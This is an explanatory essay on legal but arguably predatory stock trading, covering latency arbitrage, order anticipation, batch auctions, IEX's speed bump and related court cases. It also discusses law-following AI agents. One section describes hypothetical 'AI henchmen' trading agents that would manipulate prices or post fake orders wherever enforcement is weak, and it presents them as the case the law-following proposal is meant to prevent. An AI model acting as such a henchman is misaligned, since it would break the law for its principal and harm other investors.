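# Lawful but predatory trading, and whether obeying the law is enough for an AI trading agent

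## How stock orders are executed, and what a law-following trading agent is

Stock markets have rules against fraud, price manipulation and trading on inside information. Traders who follow these rules can still make money in ways that critics call predatory, by profiting from other people's slowness, needs they cannot hide, or trust in a broker. Critics focus mostly on a few practices. Latency arbitrage means using a speed advantage to trade at a quoted price that public information has just made out of date. Order anticipation means inferring that someone is about to trade, or is partway through a large trade, and trading ahead of them. Payment for order flow is money that a trading firm pays a broker for sending it customers' orders. These practices are largely legal in the United States, and firms already use software to carry them out. An AI agent, a system that plans and acts on a computer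 for someone else, could run such a strategy or devise a new one.

Suppose a pension fund has a standing offer on an exchange to sell 100 shares of a company at $20.02. The company publishes good news, and the shares are now worth about $20.11. A trading firm's program reads the announcement within a few thousandths of a second and buys the fund's shares at $20.02 before the fund's broker can withdraw the offer. A moment later it sells them at $20.11, making $9 before fees. The firm paid the fund's asking price and deceived nobody, and US securities law does not forbid trading quickly on public news. Many people still think the trade is unfair, since the fund is $9 worse off only because it was slower.

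Suppose the program was an AI agent whose owner had told it to make money without breaking any rule, and it did so. Whether it did what people should want of such an agent depends partly on who bears the cost of trades like this one, and that depends on how orders become trades.

### The order book and the spread

For each stock, an exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, called an order book. It ranks the offers by price and then usually by time of arrival. A very short order book might look like this.

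| Offers to buy (bids) | Offers to sell (asks) |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at $20.00 | 200 shares at $20.02 |
| 500 shares at $19.99 | 400 shares at $20.03 |

The best bid is $20.00 and the best ask is $20.02. The 2-cent gap between them is the spread. Someone who bought a share and immediately sold it would lose the spread, so it is a rough measure of the cost of trading in a hurry.

A market order is an instruction to trade at once at whatever price is available. If sellers are offering 200 shares at $20.02 and more at $20.03, a market order to buy 300 shares takes all 200 at $20.02 and another 100 at $20.03, for an average of about $20.023. Large orders therefore push the price against the person who sends them, and a trader who can tell that one is coming knows which way the price will probably move.

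A limit order sets the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. No seller in this book is offering shares at $20.01, so a limit order to buy at that price would wait in the book as the new best bid and narrow the spread to one cent. The buyer hopes to pay less than with a market order, but risks that nobody may sell, or that someone may sell only after bad news has made $20.01 too high a price. Traders call a limit order to buy at $20.02 or more marketable, because it would trade immediately.

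The visible book shows only part of what is on offer, because exchanges also let traders hide orders. At the median exchange, trades against hidden orders rose from 16.0% of stock volume in the first quarter of 2015 to 30.7% in the second quarter of 2025, according to *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a rule proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of stock trading.

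### Market makers and adverse selection

A person who wants to sell immediately needs a buyer at that moment. Market makers fill that role. They post a bid and an ask at the same time and try to earn the spread by buying at the bid and selling at the ask. In the book above, a market maker who buys 100 shares at $20.00 and sells 100 at $20.02 makes $2. Exchanges compete for standing orders, and the SEC notes that they typically pay a rebate to whoever posted the order when someone else trades against it.

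Market makers fear adverse selection, the loss they suffer when the people who accept their prices know more than they do, or know it sooner. Suppose the shares are worth $20.01, the market maker offers to buy at $20.00 and sell at $20.02, and every trade is for 100 shares. An ordinary customer, who trades for reasons unrelated to news, pays one cent a share more than the stock is worth or accepts one cent less, so the market maker earns $1. But one in every ten customers arrives just after good news, knows that the shares are now worth $20.11, and buys at $20.02. The market maker loses $9 on that trade, as the pension fund did, which cancels the $9 earned from the other nine customers.

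If two customers in ten have the news first, the market maker earns $8 from the other eight and loses $18 to those two, so it has to widen its quotes or stop quoting. At $19.99 and $20.03 it breaks even, because it earns $2 from each of the eight ordinary customers and loses $8 to each of the other two. In general, let *p* be the share of trades that come from better-informed customers, *J* the price change they know about, and *h* half the spread. The market maker breaks even when (1 − *p*)*h* = *p*(*J* − *h*), which simplifies to *h* = *pJ*, so doubling the share of better-informed customers doubles the spread it needs.

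This simplified model ignores the market maker's other costs and assumes that competition holds profits at zero. But it shows how a market maker can pass on its losses from trading with fast firms. Ordinary customers who never trade with a fast firm now pay two cents a share over the value of the stock, up from one. The formula also does not depend on how the better-informed customer got the advantage. Someone who studied the company for six months costs the market maker as much as someone who read a press release a millisecond before everyone else, although most people would judge them differently.

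Some trading venues sort their users to try to limit the damage. The SEC observes that operators of private trading systems may split up the quotes on their systems so that posting a price there carries less risk of adverse selection than on an exchange.

### Many exchanges and one best price

A US stock trades in dozens of places at once, rather than in the single order book described so far. Eight exchanges traded stocks in 2005, when the SEC adopted Regulation NMS (for "national market system"), the main body of rules now in force. By June 2026 there were 17, and the SEC had approved three more that had not yet opened. Buyers and sellers also trade through 33 alternative trading systems, private venues that mostly do not display their quotes. Since the end of 2024, trading away from the exchanges has regularly exceeded half of all volume.

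A shared reference price links these places. The national best bid is the highest bid on any exchange, and the national best offer is the lowest ask. If exchange A shows $20.00 and $20.03 while exchange B shows $19.99 and $20.02, the national best prices are $20.00 and $20.02, a pair that neither exchange shows. Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, the trade-through rule, requires trading venues to have procedures reasonably designed to prevent trades at prices worse than these. When a market order to buy reaches exchange A, the exchange may not simply fill it at its own $20.03, but it can send the order to B or cancel it. The rule has exceptions, and it protects only the best quote on each exchange, and only if that quote is for at least a standard size, called a round lot.

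In June 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule, arguing that fast, well-connected markets no longer need it and that it has raised costs and helped small exchanges multiply. It remains in force unless the agency adopts a final rule. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in October that proposed changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

Traders see the national best prices at different times. Each exchange sends its best bid and ask to a securities information processor, a central computer system that picks out the highest bid and the lowest ask across all the exchanges and publishes them in the consolidated feed. Exchanges also sell direct feeds, which carry their own data straight to subscribers. A firm that buys the direct feeds can work out the national best prices sooner, because its data doesn't go through the processor first. Direct feeds can also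 show bids below the best bid and asks above the best ask.

The difference is too short for a person to notice, but trading software can act within it. If someone buys the last shares offered at $20.02 on exchange B, the national best offer becomes the $20.03 on exchange A. A firm with direct feeds sees this first. A trader who relies on the consolidated feed still sees $20.02 for a moment, and can send an order based on a price that no longer exists. The SEC says that different participants can frequently have different views of the national best prices at a given instant.

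The faster view is sold openly, but it is expensive. Larger brokers and trading venues often buy the direct feeds and combine them, and others pay a data company to do so. The SEC thinks the exchanges have some market power over the sale of data and connections, because a firm that wants to trade everywhere cannot replace one exchange's feed with another's.

### The route of a retail order

Many small investors' orders never reach an exchange. Suppose a customer uses a broker's app to enter a market order to buy 100 shares. The broker could send the order to an exchange or a private trading system, but it often sends it to a wholesaler, a trading firm that fills retail customers' orders itself. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026) names Citadel Securities and Virtu Financial as examples.

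The wholesaler looks up the national best offer, say $20.02, and sells the customer 100 shares from its own account. The trade-through rule applies to wholesalers as well as exchanges, so the customer should ordinarily pay $20.02 or less per share. Wholesalers often charge slightly less than the best offer. At $20.018, the customer would save 20 cents on the order. If the wholesaler can then buy the shares back at about $20.01, it makes about 80 cents, and it may pass some of that to the broker as payment for order flow.

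The customer does not choose the wholesaler and usually does not know which one filled the order. Instead, the broker has a duty of best execution, meaning it must seek the most favourable terms reasonably available for the customer's order. Abolishing Rule 611 would not end this duty. The wholesaler knows what sort of customer it is dealing with. Retail investors rarely have news before the market does, so *p* in the toy model is low, and a firm that trades only with them can offer a narrower spread than one that must quote to everybody on an exchange.

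### What makes a trade "predatory"

Critics use "predatory" for a strategy whose profit comes mainly from other traders' slowness, visible needs or trust, and hardly at all from a service to them. Calling a trade predatory does not make it illegal, and the firms concerned generally reject the description. They say that they supply something, such as more accurate prices or a ready buyer. Whether a given strategy deserves the name is therefore something to find out case by case, and it helps to put the same questions to each:

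- Who loses?
- Does the loser get anything in return?
- Did the loser consent, or have a way to avoid it?

The pension fund's trade shows why each of these is harder than it looks, because the party on the other side of a trade may not be the one who ultimately bears the loss. The fund lost $9 on its standing offer. If the offer had belonged to a market maker, the market maker would have taken the immediate loss. But market makers expect such losses and cover them with a wider spread, so its other customers would eventually have paid, a cent at a time.

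In return, the fund got a sale at the price it had named, which would have satisfied it a minute earlier, but it got nothing for the rise in value. Fast traders as a group may still benefit slower ones, for instance by keeping prices up to date across 17 exchanges, but one trade cannot show whether they do.

Consent is even harder to judge. Nobody made the fund post a standing offer, and anyone who posts one knows that news may arrive. The fund could have posted smaller orders, left them up for less time or hired a faster broker. But each of these costs money, and a precaution that costs more than the loss it prevents is not a realistic option. A retail customer whose broker picks the wholesaler has also agreed to the account terms, but probably without much idea of what they allow.

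### Law-following agents and AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, gives a name and a fairly exact definition to an agent that serves its owner and refuses to break the law. The paper starts from the ordinary relation between an agent and a principal, the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts. It calls an AI agent loyal if the agent consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. This definition of loyalty doesn't settle what the agent does when its principal tells it to commit an illegal act, or when an illegal act would profit the principal.

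A law-following AI refuses to break the law for its principal. Such agents are "loyal to their principals, but only within the bounds of the law". The alternative is what the authors call an AI henchman, which is just as loyal but considers only the penalties for breaking a law, and will break it when the expected gain to its principal exceeds the expected penalty. A henchman may still obey the law most of the time. The authors compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being caught in a traffic stop.

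In a stock market, a henchman and a law-following agent would behave differently wherever enforcement is weak. The henchman would manipulate prices on an exchange without good surveillance but not on one with it, while the law-following agent would refrain on both. Both would be willing to buy the pension fund's shares, because buying them was legal.

*Law-Following AI* connects this contrast to an old one in legal philosophy. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, described a "bad man" who wants to know the law only to predict what the courts will do to him. H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, described an "internal point of view", the attitude of people who accept a rule as a guide to their own conduct, whether or not they think it is morally good. The authors want AI agents to behave as Hart's rule-followers do, and they leave aside whether a machine can hold an attitude.

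O'Keefe and colleagues rely on language models' ability to work out what the law requires by reading statutes and court decisions, reasoning about them and consulting a lawyer in hard cases. Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. The newer approach is better suited to a trading agent because securities law has many standards, such as "the most favourable terms reasonably available", that no one can easily turn into a formula.

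Despite the proposal's name, its authors do not claim that an agent must obey every law. They care most about foundational laws, such as the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and less about what they call niche areas. They would also let an agent sometimes take an action that it judges might turn out to be illegal. They think the case for the proposal is strongest where AI agents exercise government power, because officials' immunities make lawsuits a weak check there. They say they are unsure about other settings, which include a private firm's trading agent. Securities fraud is a crime, so the law against it is presumably among the foundational ones, but it is much less clear whether they would include the detailed rules on handling orders.

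### Intent, law and values

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems follow some standard, called the alignment target. *Law-Following AI* distinguishes three kinds of target.

An intent-aligned agent does what its principal means it to do, which the authors regard as an unsolved technical problem. Intent alignment puts no limit on what the principal may want, so a perfectly intent-aligned agent would help a crooked owner do wrong. A law-aligned agent serves its principal's intent only within the law. A value-aligned agent serves it within ethical constraints, which usually come from the company that developed the system and which the principal cannot override.

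Suppose a firm wants as much profit as possible and does not care how it gets it. An agent aligned only to the firm's intent would buy the pension fund's shares and, if it expected to get away with it, also post fake orders to move the price. A law-aligned agent would buy the shares but refuse to post the fake orders. A value-aligned agent would presumably refuse to post them too, but whether it bought the shares would depend on which values its developer had chosen and how it weighed a $9 loss to a slower trader. The authors recommend law over values as the main constraint to add to intent, chiefly because laws have a democratic legitimacy that a company's choice of values lacks. They do not say that law should be the only constraint, or that agents should never reason about morality.

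Law-alignment also involves a choice about how to interpret the law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, grant that the law is "certainly not a complete guide to moral behavior". They also ask whether a law-following agent should be a textualist, who reads a rule according to the ordinary meaning of its words, or a purposivist, who reads it in light of what it was meant to achieve. The two readings usually agree, but they differ over loopholes, where the wording of a rule permits conduct that defeats its purpose. A textualist agent could make a trade that a purposivist agent would turn down, and each would be following the law as it interprets it. The workshop did not settle which approach an agent should take.

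## Latency arbitrage: trading on prices that are out of date

The firm that bought the pension fund's shares at $20.02 was practising the simplest form of latency arbitrage, with one fast buyer and one slow seller. On a real exchange, several fast firms often spot the same out-of-date offer, and the seller may be a market maker trying to withdraw the offer with its own software. The trade then becomes a race, and some of its cost falls on people who take no part in it.

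### One race, step by step

Suppose a fund's shares track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and are worth $10.01. A market maker bids $10.00 for the shares and offers to sell 1,000 of them at $10.02. Traders in Chicago buy and sell futures, which are contracts to trade the same index at a set price on a later date.

1. The futures price jumps. Anyone watching Chicago can work out that the fund's shares are now worth $10.05.
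2. The market maker's program sends the exchange a message cancelling its offer.
3. At almost the same moment, four other trading firms each send an order to buy 1,000 shares at $10.02.
4. The exchange's computer handles the five messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order comes first, its sender gets shares worth $10,050 for $10,020 and is $30 better off.
5. The exchange tells the market maker that it was too late to cancel, and tells the other three buyers that no shares are left at that price.

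Traders call this sniping a stale quote. A market maker cannot escape it just by being fast. If all five firms are equally fast, the market maker has only a one-in-five chance of its message arriving first and saving its $30. It could pay for a faster connection, but if its rivals did the same, its chance would fall back to one in five.

The firms in this race all have the same information. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace the problem to the way exchanges work. An exchange that accepts messages at any instant and processes them one at a time has to put one first, even when five firms react to the same public news at the same moment with the same equipment. The firm that happens to be first makes the profit.

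### Why investors pay for the race

In the model that Budish and his co-authors developed, competition moves the spread to the point where income from ordinary investors equals the expected loss to snipers. In its simplest form, with every trade the same size, the condition is

*I* × *s*/2 = *R* × *L*

Here *s* is the spread, so an investor pays the market maker *s*/2 per share. *I* is the average number of investors who trade each minute. *R* is the average number of public price jumps each minute big enough to start a race, and *L* is the market maker's average loss per share when a sniper reaches its quote first.

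In the example, *s*/2 is one cent and *L* is three cents, so the condition holds if three investors arrive for every jump. The three investors each trade 1,000 shares and pay the market maker $10, and the sniper then takes all $30. The earlier formula, *h* = *pJ*, also gives one cent, since one trade in four is a snipe and the price jumps by four cents.

The formula holds even though a fast market maker wins some races. With five equally fast firms, the market maker loses $30 in four races out of five, an average of $24 per jump, and keeps $6 of the $30 it earned from investors. Each sniper also averages $6 per jump, by winning $30 one time in five. A fast firm that narrowed its spread would therefore earn less from quoting than it could from sniping, so it has no reason to narrow the spread. A slow market maker, which loses every race, needs the same two-cent spread just to break even.

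Firms also spend heavily on speed. In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a straight fibre-optic cable between New York and Chicago that saved about three milliseconds. Budish argues in his slides for the New York Fed's *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* (HFT stands for high-frequency trading) that this arms race leaves the total profit from sniping roughly constant, because a faster industry still has one winner per price jump. In ordinary markets, competition would shrink that profit. The money firms spend on winning is a waste from society's point of view, on top of what investors pay.

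### Finding the losers of a race

The model gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Sniping was hard to measure for years because ordinary market data record only trades, new orders and successful cancellations. They omit buy orders that arrive too late and expire, and cancellations that arrive too late to take effect. A researcher could see that someone had bought 1,000 shares at $10.02, but not that three rivals were a few microseconds (millionths of a second) behind.

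Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found those rivals in the exchange's messages. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British markets regulator, used its legal powers to obtain every message between the London Stock Exchange and its traders for the large companies in the FTSE 350 index. The data cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the error messages sent when a trader's order or cancellation fails. A single clock stamped each message as it reached the edge of the exchange's system, so the researchers could tell, to within a microsecond, whose message arrived first.

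The researchers counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock, at the same price and on the same side of the book, and at least one succeeded while another failed. At least one had to be trying to trade rather than cancel an order. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. That window averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

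For the average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, they found 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, fewer than two pairs a day would land that close together. The most common margin between the first winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange first, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it second. Races in a typical FTSE 100 stock took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for about 22% of the day's trading volume.

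Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses in races. They did about 80% of the sniping but had posted only 42% of the quotes that snipers hit; other traders had posted the rest. Four of the six were mainly snipers, taking about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided. The other two did a lot of both.

The fastest firms also lost money to snipers, as the model predicts. The top six tried to cancel in about 35% of the races where their quotes were at stake, while slower firms tried in under 8%. But when snipers did hit their quotes, the two groups lost nearly the same amount, an average of 1.70 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for the top six and 1.93 for everyone else.

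### What the races cost

The average race in a FTSE 100 stock was worth about half a tick per share (a tick is the smallest amount a price can move), or roughly £2 in total. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money a second later, when the price did not move as far as expected.

Race profits totalled 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. Aquilina and colleagues call this ratio a tax because traders outside the races ultimately pay it. An investor who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 53 pence, and a group of funds that trades £1 billion pays about £53,000.

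To work out what investors would save without sniping, the researchers divided that 0.53 basis points by the effective spread, the distance between the price a trader pays and the midpoint of the bid and the ask. The effective spread averaged just over 3 basis points, so the saving is about 17%. They also report that races account for about a third of the effective spread. That figure is larger because it includes the whole price movement around each race, while the 17% leaves out the half-spread that the sniper pays to trade.

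Scaling the London result up by trading volume gives about $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide, or about $7 billion for 2020, when the pandemic made trading unusually heavy and volatile. These totals depend heavily on how far apart in time two messages can be and still count as part of the same race.

| Two or more participants within | Share of volume in races | Tax on all trading, in basis points | Saving without sniping |
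|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| the main definition | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

The worldwide estimate for 2018 therefore ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The narrowest window almost certainly misses real races, and the widest probably includes some trades where one firm knew something first. The tax's existence is well established, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction.

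The evidence has other gaps. The messages come from one exchange in one country, and the worldwide total assumes that other stock markets are similar, although trading in the United States is split among many more venues. The total also leaves out futures, currencies and government bonds. The method misses traders who saw they were too late and sent no message. It may also count some races for quotes that weren't out of date. About 12% of races followed a change in the stock's own best price that could mean someone had just posted an unusually generous quote and fast firms raced to accept it. The data also don't show for whom the losing firms were trading. A participant outside the top six might be a pension fund's broker or another trading company that was slightly slower.

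The 17% is also a calculation from a model. Nobody switched off sniping in London and watched what happened to the spread.

The $5 billion figure is still used. A federal appeals court put investors' losses at roughly that much a year in a May 2026 ruling, according to InvestmentNews' *Citadel loses SEC fight as appeals court upholds IEX options trading speedbump* (2026). Because the figure rests on nine weeks of British trading in 2015, it is a weak guide to American markets eleven years later, except as an order of magnitude.

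### The case for fast traders

Defenders of high-frequency trading argue that it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, according to *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015). When futures rise in Chicago, somebody has to bring the price of the tracking fund into line, and fast firms do it almost at once. Many of them are also market makers, whose quotes let other people trade cheaply. The loss on any one trade is tiny. The head of an industry lobby group went further in 2016 and called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth".

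Latency arbitrage does help keep prices consistent, but the winner of a race contributes very little to this. The runner-up would usually have made the same trade a few microseconds later, and no investor's decision depends on a price being correct that much sooner. The trade may not even be necessary, because the price would also have been right if the market maker had cancelled its quote in time. But slower firms seldom tried to cancel, so some of their quotes might have stayed wrong for longer without snipers. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that these firms usually learned of the trade before they realised their quote was stale.

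Trading did become much cheaper, with narrower spreads, as computers replaced people on trading floors, but most of that improvement came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before races shrank to microseconds. Fast firms still provide useful quotes, and the top six earned a thin profit of about 0.35 basis points on them outside races. But quoting and sniping are separate activities, even when one firm does both, so the benefits of quoting don't justify sniping. Nor does the model support the argument that sniping profits help to pay for quoting. In the model, the more a fast firm can earn by sniping, the wider the spread it demands before it agrees to quote.

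The point about small losses is the strongest. Aquilina and colleagues agree that ordinary households need not worry about latency arbitrage when they save for retirement, but add that large investors' costs would fall noticeably without it. Those investors include pension funds, so households still bear some of the cost, in amounts too small to notice.

It is less clear whether the people who lose to sniping consent to it. Professional market makers know about sniping and set their prices to allow for it, so they are hardly victims. Investors who pay the wider spread agree to the quoted price, but they can't avoid the part that covers market makers' sniping losses unless they trade on a venue that prevents racing. On this evidence, sniping is close to what critics mean by predatory, since almost all of the profit comes from being first and the benefit to others lasts a few microseconds.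 It is also one of the milder examples, because the immediate losers are mostly professionals and each investor bears a small share of the cost.

### Why it is lawful

The main US law against securities fraud, Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, forbids "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 applies it. A sniper makes no false statement and intends to carry out the order it sends. It acts on public news, so the rules against insider trading do not apply. It owes no duty to the person on the other side, an anonymous stranger on an exchange who chose the price. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a mechanism meant to stop sniping in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022). The judges observed that "no one in this case has alleged that latency arbitrage is unlawful", as The Trade reported in *Citadel Securities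 loses 'Flash Boys' appeal*.

Investors therefore challenged the practice in court by suing the exchanges that sell faster access. In April 2014 the city of Providence, Rhode Island, filed a suit on behalf of a class of investors, and other pension funds joined it. They accused seven exchanges of rigging the market by selling co-location, fast data feeds and complex order types to high-frequency firms. Co-location is the right to keep a server next to the exchange's own, and some firms paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a month for it. Complex order types are pre-programmed instructions that could, for example, keep an order hidden and then move it ahead of others in the queue.

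Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case in 2015, partly because exchanges have immunity when they act as regulators. The Second Circuit revived it in *City of Providence, Rhode Island v. BATS Global Markets, Inc.* (2017). It held that exchanges act as businesses when they sell server space and data, so they have no special immunity for those sales. It also held that the investors had described a possible fraud. The exchanges had told the public that these products existed, but the investors alleged that the exchanges had hidden how the products worked and their combined effect. A court has to assume at that stage that such allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the exchanges had done anything wrong.

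To prove that they had been harmed, the investors relied on David Lauer, a former high-frequency trader. Lauer looked at what happened to prices just after each trade in a sample of 100 stocks. Slower firms did worse when a high-frequency firm had taken their quotes than when another slow firm had, and Lauer estimated the damage at nearly $480,000 a day in those stocks alone. In March 2022 Furman excluded this evidence, finding the method unreliable and too loosely tied to the facts of the case, and ruled for the exchanges. The judge added that the reports would not have been enough even if they had been admissible, because they did not track which firms had used the three products. The reports could show harm from high-frequency traders, but the investors were not suing the traders and did not claim that high-frequency trading was unlawful in itself. The investors filed a notice of appeal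 that April, as FX News Group's *Institutional investors challenge major stock exchanges' win in HFT case* (2022) reported.

The exchanges won because the investors could not trace their losses to the products, so the ruling leaves open whether selling speed in this way could be fraud. According to Steptoe's *Second Circuit Affirms Judge Forrest's Dismissal of Flash Boys Suit*, a related suit failed because the investors relied on state contract law, and the court would not let state law override the SEC's decision that exchanges may sell faster data.

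The SEC requires that fees be reasonable and that terms not discriminate unfairly, and it bars an exchange from releasing data on its private feeds before sending the same data to the consolidated feed. It brought cases against the New York Stock Exchange over its data feeds in 2012 and over co-location in 2014. In effect, an exchange may sell a head start as long as any trader can buy it on the same published terms.

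### Batch auctions

Budish and his co-authors propose ending the race by changing how exchanges match orders. In their system, which they call frequent batch auctions, an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at once at a single price. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) suggested an interval of a full second in an earlier version of the paper.

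Suppose the futures price jumps halfway through an interval of a tenth of a second. The market maker has 50,000 microseconds to withdraw its offer at $10.02, so a rival that is 10 microseconds faster gains nothing. That advantage would matter only if the jump came in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which is one ten-thousandth of the time.

Even a market maker that fails to cancel has some protection. Four snipers want its 1,000 shares, and the auction gives the shares to the highest bidder rather than the earliest. A sniper that bids $10.02 loses to one that bids $10.03, and the bidding continues until the price is close to $10.05. The market maker then sells for roughly what the shares are worth.

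The full version of the model shows how much this could save. Let *K* be the average number of price jumps each minute that only some traders know about, because they have private information. In a continuous market the condition for the spread becomes

*I* × *s*/2 = (*R* + *K*) × *L*

Batch auctions remove *R*, the public jumps, but not *K*, so the spread does not fall to zero. Aquilina and colleagues got their 17% estimate by comparing the two versions of this condition.

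Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2020), in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions*, point out that the protection batch auctions offer depends on snipers bidding against each other. If auctions are very frequent, a single fast trader may be the only one to react in time and can then take the stale quote without competition. In their model, longer intervals and faster trading both help because they bring more snipers into the same auction. The model in eflab's *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* supports Budish and his co-authors as long as nobody has private information. Once some investors do, batch auctions no longer always beat continuous trading, because market makers can charge more than they need to cover their losses. Neither result undermines the diagnosis of sniping, but together they imply that the size of the saving depends on the length of the interval and the mix of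 traders.

Exchanges also have a commercial reason to resist change, because they earn money from selling speed and the firms that win races bring them a lot of trading. Aquilina and colleagues note that everyone who profits from the race has a strong incentive to keep the present system.

### Speed bumps and Citadel's lawsuits

IEX, an exchange that opened in 2016, keeps continuous trading but delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a 38-mile coil of cable. Delaying every message equally would not protect a market maker, because its cancellation would also arrive late. IEX therefore adjusts the market maker's quote itself. It uses a published formula, the crumbling quote indicator, to predict from prices on other exchanges when the national best bid or offer is about to change.

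IEX introduced the D-Limit order in October 2020. It uses this prediction to change an order's price when that price is about to become stale (Markets Media). In the running example, the market maker offers its shares on IEX at $10.02 as a D-Limit order. When offers at $10.02 start to disappear from other exchanges, IEX's formula predicts that the price is about to rise. IEX raises the market maker's price while the snipers' orders are still in the coil, so nothing is for sale at $10.02 when those orders arrive.

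Citadel Securities, a wholesaler and one of the largest high-frequency traders, sued the SEC for approving D-Limit. It argued that the agency had too little evidence and that the law does not allow an exchange to delay orders in this way. The New York Stock Exchange and others filed a brief supporting Citadel. Better Markets (2021), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, supported the SEC in a brief that called latency arbitrage "predatory". In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit upheld the approval. The judges framed the question as whether the SEC may let an exchange innovate, and their ruling left firms such as Citadel free to keep seeking an advantage from speed elsewhere.

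The dispute returned when IEX planned an exchange for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. The SEC approved the exchange in September 2025 with the same 350-microsecond delay, and Citadel sued again. This time Citadel also disputed that latency arbitrage was a real problem in options trading, and argued that the design discriminated unfairly and restricted competition. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) rejected all five of Citadel's objections on May 29. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported that the ruling cleared the way for IEX to open the exchange later in the year.

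Citadel's complaint about discrimination has some substance. IEX's formula treats a sniper the same as an ordinary buyer whose order happens to arrive just as the price is about to rise, so the offer moves away from both. According to Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange*, the SEC acknowledged that the design for options would directly benefit some market makers over other participants. Investors gain only if those market makers pass on their savings through narrower spreads or larger quotes.

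The rulings are weak evidence that these protections benefit investors. Both courts asked whether the SEC had acted reasonably, and the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* describes the 2026 decision as deferring to the agency both on whether the problem exists and on whether the remedy works. Measuring the benefit would require comparing what investors pay in total with and without the protection. That total has to include trades on other exchanges, because a sniper that finds the quote gone on IEX can still race for the same stock elsewhere.

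## Order anticipation: trading ahead of other people's orders

IEX's 350-microsecond delay can protect a quote from a sniper, but it does little for a fund that needs a whole day to fill a large order. During that day, other traders can notice the order and trade ahead of the rest of it, which is called order anticipation. Speed helps them, but most of their profit comes from knowing that the fund still has more to buy.

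Critics often call order anticipation front-running, but regulators use that term more narrowly, for trading ahead of a client's order by misusing confidential knowledge of it. The two practices differ in how the firm learns of the order. They can look identical in the trading record, since in both a firm buys just before a large buyer does, and they can cost the buyer the same amount.

### One large order, step by step

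Suppose a pension fund began buying a company's shares yesterday and wants another 200,000 today. Sellers are offering about 20,000 shares at $50.00 and the rest at higher prices, so one big market order would push the price up sharply. The fund's broker uses software to split the order into 400 pieces of 500 shares and send them out over the day. If nobody noticed the buying, the fund would pay an average of $50.03 per share.

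1. A trading firm's program has worked out from yesterday's trades that someone buys 500 shares every minute or so, whatever the price.
2. When the market opens, the firm buys the 20,000 shares on offer at $50.00.
3. Other sellers see the price rising and ask for more.
4. The fund still needs its shares, so it keeps buying. It pays the firm $50.05 for the 20,000 shares, and pays other sellers an average of $50.05 for the remaining 180,000.

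The firm makes five cents a share, or $1,000. The fund's average price has risen by two cents on 200,000 shares, which costs it $4,000.

| | Without the firm | With the firm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund pays | $10,006,000 | $10,010,000 | $4,000 more |
| The firm gains | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 more |
| Other sellers receive | $10,006,000 | $10,009,000 | $3,000 more |

The missing $3,000 goes to the other sellers, who raised their prices once the market started moving. Some of them may be pension funds too. The firm's profit is therefore a poor measure of the fund's loss. A study that added up order anticipators' profits would miss three-quarters of the loss here, and a court that made the firm hand over its gains would recover only a quarter of it.

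The firm also took less risk than it seems. If the price had started to fall, the fund would probably have kept buying, and the firm could have sold it the 20,000 shares at a small loss. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a request for public comment on how stock trading had changed, describes the large buyer's demand as a free option for the anticipator.

The anticipator does not appear to provide the fund with a service. It sold the fund shares that the fund could have bought for itself at $50.00, whereas a market maker who sold it 20,000 shares would have supplied something the fund lacked. The SEC uses a similar test to distinguish order anticipation from an ordinary search for someone to trade with. An investor who wants to sell looks for a large buyer, and both gain from the trade. It matters little to an anticipator whether it finds a buyer or a seller,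 because it first trades in the same direction as whoever it finds.

### Reading the market and misusing a client's order

The firm in the example used only public trades. It broke no duty and took nobody's information, so the SEC treats its strategy as order anticipation and not as misconduct. In its release, the SEC did not propose a ban, but it asked whether such strategies were harming long-term investors and quoted a 2003 textbook that called order anticipators "parasitic traders". It also raised the opposite possibility, that order anticipation might become less profitable because so many traders have fast trading tools.

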